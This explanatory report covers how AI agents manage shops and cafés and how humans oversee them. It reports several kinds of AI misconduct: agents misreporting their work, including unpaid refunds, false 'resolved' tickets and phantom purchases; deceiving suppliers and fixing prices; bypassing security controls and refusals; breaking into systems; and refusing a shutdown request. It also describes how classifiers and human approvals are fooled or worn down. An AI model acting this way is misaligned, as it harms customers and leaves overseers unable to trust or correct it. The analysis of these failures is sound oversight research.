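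Other writers start from agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. It generally holds a business to what its human agent does within the authority the business gave or appeared to give. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for describing what can go wrong with AI agents, such as doubtful loyalty, too much discretion, or access to information that the owner lacks. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Kolt therefore calls for new legal and technical infrastructure.

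Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* recommends updating agency law step by step rather than designing a new system from scratch, because nobody can anticipate all the complications. The argument is persuasive for refunds, where mistakes cost little and courts will see plenty of cases to learn from, but less so for catastrophic risks, where the first incident could do more damage than any court could put right.

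### Agents without owners

All these rules need a person or a company to sue. *Law-Following AI* observes that even animal protection laws work by imposing duties on humans. Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain draw on animal law to think about agents that may have nobody to answer for them. Farrar explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) that medieval English law distinguished between safe dogs, dangerous dogs, foxes and wolves. The researchers similarly sort AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can answer for them. Weinstock gives an example of each type in Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

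| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread rumours about a person who had rejected its code |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that empties people's crypto wallets |

The shop's refund agent has a known owner, so the customer would sue that owner. Weinstock wants owners to be answerable for agents that can't currently be traced to them, too. A bank's website could, for instance, turn away any agent that doesn't carry a digital ID naming its owner. With a similar rule on code-sharing sites, Scott Shambaugh could have found out who was behind the agent that attacked him.

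Weinstock also suggests that the law may eventually need to let people sue an AI system itself, much as they can sue a corporation. An article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, the law has treated nonhuman things as persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but each acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. Calling an ownerless agent a legal person would not give it an officeholder or money to pay the people it harms.

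The animal categories have a weakness too, because Weinstock's measure of how "domesticated" an agent is combines how well people can control it with whether it has a responsible owner. An agent can escape control and still have one. Farrar presents the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems as an example of the wolf scenario, but everyone soon knew whose agent it was, and OpenAI has plenty of money. A victim would have a much better chance of compensation than someone bitten by a wolf, which has no owner to claim from.

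### Who pays and who had control

The same distinction applies to the people and companies involved with the kettle.

| Party | Control over the refusal | Does it owe the customer $80? |
|---|---|---|
| The employee at the counter | None | No, but she has to deal with the complaint |
| The shop's owner | Chose the agent, set its permissions and could have read its notes | Yes, through the business |
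| The company that supplied the agent | Chose the default settings and how the agent saves notes | Probably not, unless it made promises of its own |
| The model's developer | Trained the model, but knew nothing about this shop | Probably not |

The law holds the party with the most control liable, which is fair. But this gives the owner a reason to fix the agent only if customers make claims. Suppose a shop's agent wrongly refuses 200 refunds of $80 in a year, so customers lose $16,000. If one in twenty takes the shop to court, the shop pays back $800 and keeps $15,200, less its legal costs. An employee who makes up a plausible reason for each refusal reduces claims further, even if she only wants to get through the conversation.

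Under some laws, who pays doesn't depend on who was in control. Most American states require employers to have workers' compensation insurance, which covers medical costs and part of lost wages after a work injury, regardless of fault. In exchange, employees generally can't sue their employer for negligence. An employee who fell on her ninth day in a row could therefore receive money without a dispute over whether the owner, the supplier or the model was to blame. But the insurer can also pay her claim without anyone finding out why she was on the roster for nine days, so she could return to work under the same agent.

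A refund for the kettle has the same limitation. The owner can pay the customer that afternoon, but the agent will keep refusing opened kettles until somebody deletes the rule from its notes. The employee at the counter will probably hear about the problem first, and she doesn't have access to those notes.

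## How well do agents manage ongoing work today?

Since April 2026, an AI agent has managed a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, the startup behind it, began with vending machines and has also put another agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. These trials are the most direct evidence of how well agents manage ongoing work, because the agents spend real money and give instructions to real employees.

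These results are hard to interpret. Andon Labs didn't open a second shop under a human manager for comparison. Most of the figures come from the company or its founders, who benefit from publicity whether the agents succeed or fail. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the company announced in September that it was opening up its platform, which also gives it a commercial interest.

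### The vending machines

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a fridge with an iPad attached. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, while Andon Labs restocked the fridge. Anthropic's employees talked the model into giving them discount codes, often by complaining that it was unfair for a colleague to have one. It sold many products at a loss and gave others away. In about a month, the value of the business fell from $1,000 to under $800. At one point the model claimed to be human and called security on employees, then used April Fools' Day to explain its behaviour.

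*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of the trial, nevertheless argues that companies would adopt an imperfect AI if it could compete with human performance at a lower cost in some cases. By that standard, an agent's running cost matters as much as its mistakes.

The AI-run vending machines got better. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven of them, with more than $14,000 in total sales, but didn't report their profit. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models and better tools had largely ended the loss-making weeks. Part of the improvement came from making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that, after a year, he didn't think humans could do much better.

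That may be true when customers mostly want snacks, but reporters at The Wall Street Journal bankrupted another machine by manipulating its agent into giving away the entire inventory. In 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists tried to break a newer agent, Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead. It also refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a person. The journalist wasn't the owner, so the refusal may have been correct, but the test didn't show whether Vendo would have obeyed its owner.

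When dozens of requests arrived at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived barely in time. Petersson concluded that the agents do better when the operation is simpler.

### A shop with an AI manager

The company signed a three-year lease for Andon Market and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. Luna had to open a shop and make a profit. It runs on Anthropic's Claude models, although accounts from August differ on whether it was using Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 at the time. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It manages the shop through email, Slack, a phone line and security cameras.

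*On Running a Real Business*, a post by the agent Luna, lists decisions from one week that no person had approved, including orders for tinned seafood and changes to the employees' schedule. Luna referred other matters, such as a broken checkout tool, to "the Board". On Feng and colleagues' scale, this puts the people at Andon Labs somewhere between approvers and observers. Luna also claims in the post to own the outcomes, including any failure of the shop. But Andon Labs signed the lease, supplied the money and legally employs the staff. It guarantees their pay so that nobody's livelihood depends on the agent's judgment alone.

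Luna first hired two or three people, depending on the account, and the founders told Good Morning America that they only watched the hiring. Luna turned down some candidates who understood AI well because they had no retail experience, which is a defensible choice for a shop. Its interviews lasted five to fifteen minutes, Luna did most of the talking, and about half the applicants got offers. According to RetailWire, Luna didn't mention in the job listing that an AI ran the shop, reasoning that this would "likely deter good applicants". It did tell candidates who asked directly.

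In the first weeks, Luna made mistakes that a competent human manager would probably have avoided. It scheduled nobody to work on opening day, said the shop sold tea when it didn't, and tried to hire a painter from Afghanistan. After reviewing camera footage of an employee checking a phone during a slow hour, it updated the staff handbook. SUCCESS (2026) reports that it also offered women $2 an hour less than the man it hired. There were too few employees to conclude from this gap that Luna offered women less because of their sex, but any employer would have to justify it.

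Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* describes a shop managed by an AI agent, Luna, which employees kept usable partly by overriding the agent's instructions. Luna told the staff not to use price tags, so that customers would have to phone it about every item, but they labelled the goods anyway. Luna still set the prices, and charged $48 for a book with a printed price of $25. After several months it still hadn't obtained a permit for the awning and the sign, and an employee thought a human would have obtained one long before.

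The same employee credited Luna with making room in the shop for local artists and traders. They now sell tea, ceramics and children's books there, on terms they negotiate with the agent, and the shop hosts craft evenings. Another worker told Pirate Wires, in *The first human fired by AI* (2026), that the job was the easiest he had ever had, and described his manager as "a damn near non-entity". Nasha Niva's *AI Network First Self-Fires a Person*, which retells a report in Time, quotes a worker who said that the arrangement made him sick but that he needed the job.

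### Where the money went

By September, about $62,000 of the $100,000 remained. By Schäfer's account, the shop had taken in about $25,000 from 800 products. That was less than the roughly $26,000 spent on computing power for Luna, the manager, before rent, stock or wages.

The balance may also understate the loss. If Luna started with $100,000, took in $25,000 and had $62,000 left, it spent about $63,000. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $30,000 over four months. Rent and computing total $56,000, which leaves $7,000 for stock, fittings and the wages of at least two people, so Andon Labs probably paid some of these costs separately.

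Petersson blamed the losses on Luna's leniency and lack of business sense, and the agent showed plenty of both. It ordered a thousand toilet seat covers and listed them as merchandise, reordered products that weren't selling, and granted days off even when the shop had to close as a result. Still, rent and computing alone came to more than twice the revenue, so a stricter manager with better business sense would probably have lost money too, as many new shops do in their first months. The computing bill counts more clearly against the agent. It was $6,500 a month, or $78,000 a year, which would probably have been enough to hire a human manager.

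### Who decided to fire the employee?

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced what it believed was the first dismissal of a human employee by an AI boss. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The published accounts put the emphasis in different places, but most of them fit into one sequence:

1. Before hiring anyone, Luna wrote a handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would trigger a formal warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.
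2. The handbook disappeared from Luna's working memory. According to TechFeed, the agent formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. On one shift, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late.
3. Somebody at Andon Labs asked Luna to find the handbook and check whether the employee had complied with it. Luna suggested a warning.
4. The same person replied that the employee had already had several conversations about lateness, and asked whether they were really right for the job.
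5. Luna recommended parting ways.
6. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Luna had advised that it should happen in a conversation.

Petersson admitted that the question in the fourth step was leading because it made clear which answer the lab expected. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports the company's position that it intervenes only when the agent makes an illegal or unethical decision. That is hard to reconcile with this case, in which the company stepped in because the agent hadn't made a decision. The same article describes months of escalating warnings and extra training, although Luna had not recorded most of the late arrivals.

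MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports that staff checked the legal and ethical implications in the final human review. That is narrower than deciding afresh whether the employee should be fired, but the reviewers hardly needed to decide that, because the lab's question had already implied its view. Luna wrote the rule and made the recommendation, while people opened the case, supplied the fact that changed the recommendation, checked the result and delivered the news.

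Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with other models. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the most advanced ones reached the same conclusion as Luna, while weaker ones hesitated. If the replays included the leading question, this may show only that better models are better at recognizing the answer a question suggests.

The company concluded that a human boss would have acted much sooner. Luna usually replied "no worries", which suggested that nothing was wrong. A formal warning after the third late arrival might have been kinder, because it would have given the employee a clear chance to improve. Luna also had trouble enforcing its instructions. It approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. After the dismissal, Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first scheduled interview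 and may have been underqualified.

### The café in Stockholm

Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini, manages Andon Café. The café opened on 18 April 2026 with a budget of about $21,000. Baristas make the coffee and serve customers, and Mona sends them instructions on Slack. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona did much of the work of opening the café. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, set up accounts with bakeries and obtained a permit for outdoor seating.

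Ordering supplies every day was harder. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and missed the order deadline on others, when the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff told it there was no stove, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. To avoid having fresh tomatoes spoil, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. It also told a barista to expect a 150-person event that didn't exist.

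Some of the harm fell on people outside the café. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that Mona sent suppliers "EMERGENCY" emails when it wanted to undo its mistakes, and that the police had to deal with a sketch it had made for its seating application. None of these people had agreed to be part of an experiment. The harm was small, but it doesn't appear in the café's accounts, so even a profitable agent could be wasting other people's time.

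Petersson said that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. That would be meaningful because Swedish rules are demanding, but his statement is the only evidence for it. An entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), offers contrary evidence but is inconsistent. Its AI-generated summary reports no direct harm so far, while the explanation of its label refers to violations of labour rights. Passing an inspection also doesn't settle who is to blame if a customer gets food poisoning, a question that an economist at Stockholm's KTH raised with reporters, according to InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026).

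In its first few weeks, the café took in more than $5,700 but spent over three quarters of its budget. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) attributes much of the spending to one-time setup costs, so the finances could have recovered, but they don't seem to have. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, Mona's computing bill equalled or exceeded the café's revenue. Early sales had averaged more than $200 a day, so the novelty had probably worn off.

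### When software beats people

AI looks better in controlled comparisons with people. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel ran a field experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and made the hiring decisions.

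Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by people, and 18% more of them started work. Professional recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. Retention after 30 days was 17% higher, so the extra hires didn't simply quit soon after starting. Applicants rated AI and human interviews similarly, and 78% of those given a choice picked the AI. Transcripts showed that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring. This is strong evidence that software can do an important part of a manager's job better than people.

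In an older example from stock control, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions about which products to stock. The overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% on average. But the merchants did better than the tool on newer products whose sales were still growing, probably because they knew things that past sales couldn't show. The tool was much simpler than an AI agent, but the retailer would have lost something by removing either the tool or the merchants.

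Each experiment covered one kind of decision with a measurable result, and people handled the work around it. The AI interviewer didn't have to notice months later that someone it had interviewed kept arriving late. Luna had to hire people, schedule them, and remember and apply its own rules, and it had the most trouble connecting these tasks.

### Why months are harder than tasks

Suppose the kitchenware shop's agent makes 20 decisions a day, six days a week, and gets 99% of them right. Over thirteen weeks, it makes 1,560 decisions and gets about 16 wrong. The owner could tolerate 16 unrelated mistakes, such as paying an $80 refund twice. But mistakes in ongoing work often share a cause. If the agent loses the rule about rest days, it will get the roster wrong every week until somebody notices, even if it handles everything else perfectly. Likewise, in the case of Luna's missing handbook,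 a single lapse let eleven late arrivals go by.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's odd purchases on its limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. When old orders dropped out of the window, Mona no longer had any record of them. A bigger window or better notes should help, but limited memory is only part of the problem.

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, tested the same weakness in a simulation called *Vending-Bench* (2025). An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the single person who tried it. In its worst run, however, it ended with less than the initial $500. Runs often failed after the model made a small error, such as assuming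 that a delivery had already arrived, and never recovered. The failures were not clearly linked to when the context window filled up.

Newer models earn far more. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was averaging about $8,000 in a version that also starts with $500 and lasts a simulated year. It was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance. It lied to suppliers, coordinated prices with competitors, and promised a customer a refund that it never sent. The benchmark counts the unpaid refund as profit, as a shop's accounts would if the customer never complained. Luna had the opposite fault and was too generous with its employees, but Lukas Petersson worries that companies are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly.

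Simulations also leave out most of the unusual problems that real businesses face. *Vending-Bench* doesn't include, for example, a permit for an awning or an employee who opens the shop 68 minutes late. Each may come up only once in a business's life, so an agent can pass a long test without ever dealing with a problem like it.

### What users catch, and what they miss

Andon Labs ran only a few businesses, so its trials can't show which problems are common elsewhere. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville et al., 2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases in which an agent handled a task differently from how its user expected. It excluded tasks that were simply too hard for the agent. The study used a language model to help sort the posts and found 4,367 that described at least one failure. It grouped 6,623 reported failures into 23 kinds.

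| Failure | Share of reported failures | What it might look like in the kitchenware shop |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% | The agent rereads one complaint all night |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% | It pays a $150 refund despite the hundred-dollar rule |
| Departing from the expected plan | 11.5% | The owner approves a roster and the agent changes it |
| Reporting actions it never took | 10.3% | It tells a customer that her refund is on its way |
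| Taking a consequential step without asking | 4.2% | It cancels the shop's order with its main supplier |
| Asking for permission unnecessarily | 1.2% | It checks with the owner before every $5 refund |

These are shares of complaints, so they can't show how often agents fail. People rarely post when an agent works well, and most of the online communities were for programmers or people who run models on their own computers. Complaints about not following instructions or plans fell from about 31% to 21% of the total over the period, while complaints about wasted time and money rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, people gave them longer and more complex tasks. If so, problems that appear only when an agent runs for a long time have replaced some of the old ones.

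One of the rarer complaints, at 1.9%, was that an agent appeared to succeed without achieving what the user wanted. For example, a customer support agent judged on speed marked tickets as resolved before customers confirmed their problems were fixed.

The shop's owner might not notice if her agent closed complaints in the same way. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read about and rated five kinds of failure. Only 14 to 17 people judged each kind, so the individual figures are rough. Participants thought the most severe failures were also the hardest to notice. Of the 17 people asked, 15 had met an agent that agreed with them against the evidence, which is easy to see in a reply. Only 4 of 17 had experienced deceptive shortcuts, and 5 of 17 had experienced an agent that bypassed security controls.

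Those numbers may be low partly because failures are rare, but people can report only the failures they notice. Only half of the participants could describe a specific failure before reading the examples. Agents had flattered 13 of the 16 people who were asked about flattery, yet none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted. If an owner has never caught her agent reporting a refund it didn't pay, its reports may be accurate, or she may never have checked them against the bank statement.

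## Does keeping a human in charge solve the problem?

The owner of the kitchenware shop could check her agent's work at three points. She could approve each refund before the agent pays it, watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong, or review the payments at the end of the week. People call all of these keeping a "human in the loop", but each requires something different from her.

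| | Approving each action | Watching and interrupting | Reviewing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A minute or so whenever the agent asks | Steady attention for as long as it runs | A few hours that she can schedule |
| Information | What the action will do and what led to it | A live view that she can follow at the agent's speed | Records that don't come from the agent |
| Skill | Judging one case | Telling an odd but sound step from a mistake | Spotting a pattern across many cases |
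| Power | Refusing, with no other route open to the agent | Stopping the agent before the action takes effect | Undoing the action and changing the rules |

An approval is worth little if the screen doesn't show what the person is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command instead of its effects. A user who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a single action may not contain the information a reviewer needs. For example, five $90 refunds to the same bank card each pass a shop's $100 rule, and a reviewer would have to see them together to notice anything suspicious.

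Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If the owner refuses to approve a $150 refund, her agent might send the customer a $150 voucher, which she never thought to forbid.

A review at the end of the week comes too late to help the employee on her ninth day, but in time to help the customer with the kettle. The reviewer needs good records. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, gives the example of a researcher who hands a data analysis to an agent and needs to know which methods it used, which files it opened and whether she can reproduce the results. The shop's owner would need the bank statement and the messages customers received, because the agent's own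 summary may be as wrong as Ash's reports were.

### Why people stop checking

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how effective automation leaves operators less ready to step in when it fails. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same thing is happening with AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer".

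An owner who writes the roster every week knows that one employee can't work Thursdays and that the other never turns down a shift. After a year of approving the agent's rosters, she may have forgotten both facts, and the few rosters that need her judgment are those where such facts matter.

Even a well-rested reviewer has biases. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming a view of their own. Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. Software that learns what to allow from past approvals could therefore learn to allow actions that people approved only out of fatigue.

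Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

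The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers may do better when protecting their own systems. But most of the testers missed the command even early in a session, so fatigue alone can't explain why they missed it.

People push back more when they have to judge a plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, perhaps because it is easier to say what you want done than to judge whether a line of code is safe. But approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, yet departing from the plan was one of the most common complaints in the Reddit posts.

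Many people switch the prompts off. In 80 of the 290 reports about files, users had allowed every action in advance to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Attackers could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

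Tired reviewers might make later models harder to supervise. If developers train models on users' approvals, and users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible, not observed.

### How many agents can one person follow?

A manager's span of control is the number of people who report to them. The number of agents one person can manage depends on how often each agent needs a person and for how long.

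Suppose the kitchenware shop grows into a chain of thirty shops, each with an agent that makes 20 decisions a day. The owner would need ten hours a day to approve all 600 decisions at a minute each. If she only watched the agents, and each needed her for five minutes in every hour, she could in theory follow twelve, but their requests would overlap. With only eight such agents and random timing, whenever one needs her, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the others does too.

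In a real chain, the agents wouldn't need the owner at random times. Thirty agents built on the same model could all misread the same supplier's notice on the same morning. They would then all need her at once, when she would have the least time for each.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a safety filter that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second involves the human more but can lead to a worse outcome, because each request uses up attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve without reading. It is therefore safest to send fewer than all actions for review. This result comes from a model of reviewers' attention rather than observations of real reviewers, although the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

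### What experienced users do

Experienced users of Claude Code approve less and interrupt more. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Meanwhile, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping.)

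Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Someone who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which partly supports this interpretation.

The same numbers can also mean that people supervise less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns. Some interruptions have little to do with supervision, as 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already got enough help. In data from Anthropic's other customers, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving a three-hundred-step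 job one step at a time is impractical, which explains the drop but doesn't make the job any safer.

Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder work. And people whose agent deleted something important in their first month may have quit before reaching 750 sessions, so the users who remained would be those with good reason to trust it.

Counting interruptions can't show how well people supervise an agent, because they may interrupt rarely either when the agent is reliable or when they miss its mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company interprets that fall as progress and the rise in interruptions among outside users as active monitoring. Both interpretations may be correct, but confirming them would require counting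 the harmful actions that people stopped and those they missed. On the published evidence, experienced users supervise fewer actions and may be better at choosing which ones to supervise.

They also rely on the agent to call for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. This is closer to how a good employee behaves than constant prompts are. But Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. A question also helps only if it reaches the right person, and when Ash asked for confirmation before the reset, it was Natalie who gave it.

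Programmers also have ways to check an agent's work that a shop owner lacks. They can run tests, compare two versions of a file and review the work before releasing it. The owner can't test an apology to an angry customer before the agent sends it.

### When a model does the approving

In March 2026, Anthropic described a feature of Claude Code called auto mode, in which AI models take over most of the approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

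1. Reading files and searching are always allowed. So are edits inside the project's folder, because the user can review them in the version history.
2. Riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow them. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a slower check reasons through the case again.
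3. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't talk the classifier into a bad decision.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

The rules cover destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security, bypassing reviews, and interfering with other people's work. Before the agent uses a web page or file, a separate check scans it for planted instructions.

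| What Anthropic tested | Number of actions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of the safe ones |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | Let 17% through |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Let 5.7% through |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed a much larger share on tasks designed to leave the limits of the user's permission unclear.

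Auto mode nevertheless did far better than people in the experiment with planted commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%, while people refused 143. Auto mode missed only 6 of the commands that people refused, so requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. Adding a human reviewer would have raised the success rate by only about half a percentage point and would have interrupted people throughout the day.

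Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that it is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got through and wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

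Under auto mode, the user sets the task, can add rules, and decides what happens when the agent gets stuck. A model decides almost everything in between. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, this moves the user most of the way from approver to observer. Users made more decisions when they had to approve each action, but if the experiment is any guide, they made most of them without looking. Losing that kind of approval reduces safety only slightly, but it removes the basis for saying that a person approved each action, even though the terms of service still treat the agent's conduct as the user's own.

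The same thing is now happening to reviews of finished work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes a product, released in November, that reviews code changes, fixes them, and approves routine ones under a policy that the team writes. On the team that builds Claude Code, accepted changes more than doubled between June and September with Claude's review as one layer of checking, while the share that the team later reversed fell by more than 40%. These results are good, but people reverse only the mistakes they notice. In such a team, Claude writes most of the code, a Claude model can approve the commands, and another can approve the result. If these models share a blind spot, the only outside check is the human-written policy, which can't cover problems that nobody thought of.

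### Does adding a person improve the decision?

Human managers make many mistakes on their own. They forget rest days, favour people they like, and refuse refunds because they are in a bad mood. A fair test of human oversight therefore compares a person and an AI working together against each working alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared people working with AI to each working alone in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better. Combining them hurt performance mainly on tasks that involved choosing between options, and improved it on tasks that involved creating something. It tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. A person who is worse than the AI at a task is usually also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

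Most of those experiments used simpler systems that gave a prediction or suggestion. In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested a coding agent with 50 professional analysts (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). The analysts had to decide whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advisory programme or end it. Along the way, they faced choices with two defensible answers, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each choice, a coin flip secretly determined which answer the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

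On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the coin flip 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Analysts who had already chosen a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

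Following the agent wasn't a mistake here, because both answers were reasonable. The study is also small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes. But the effect is large and is a particular problem for accountability. If the shop's owner approves a roster and later explains it to an employee, she may sincerely give the agent's reasons as her own.

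The agent also seems to have improved the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, states that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The coin flips decided what the agent favoured, not who used it, so this comparison is less reliable than the main result. If it holds up, the agent helped the analysts do more competent work while making them less independent.

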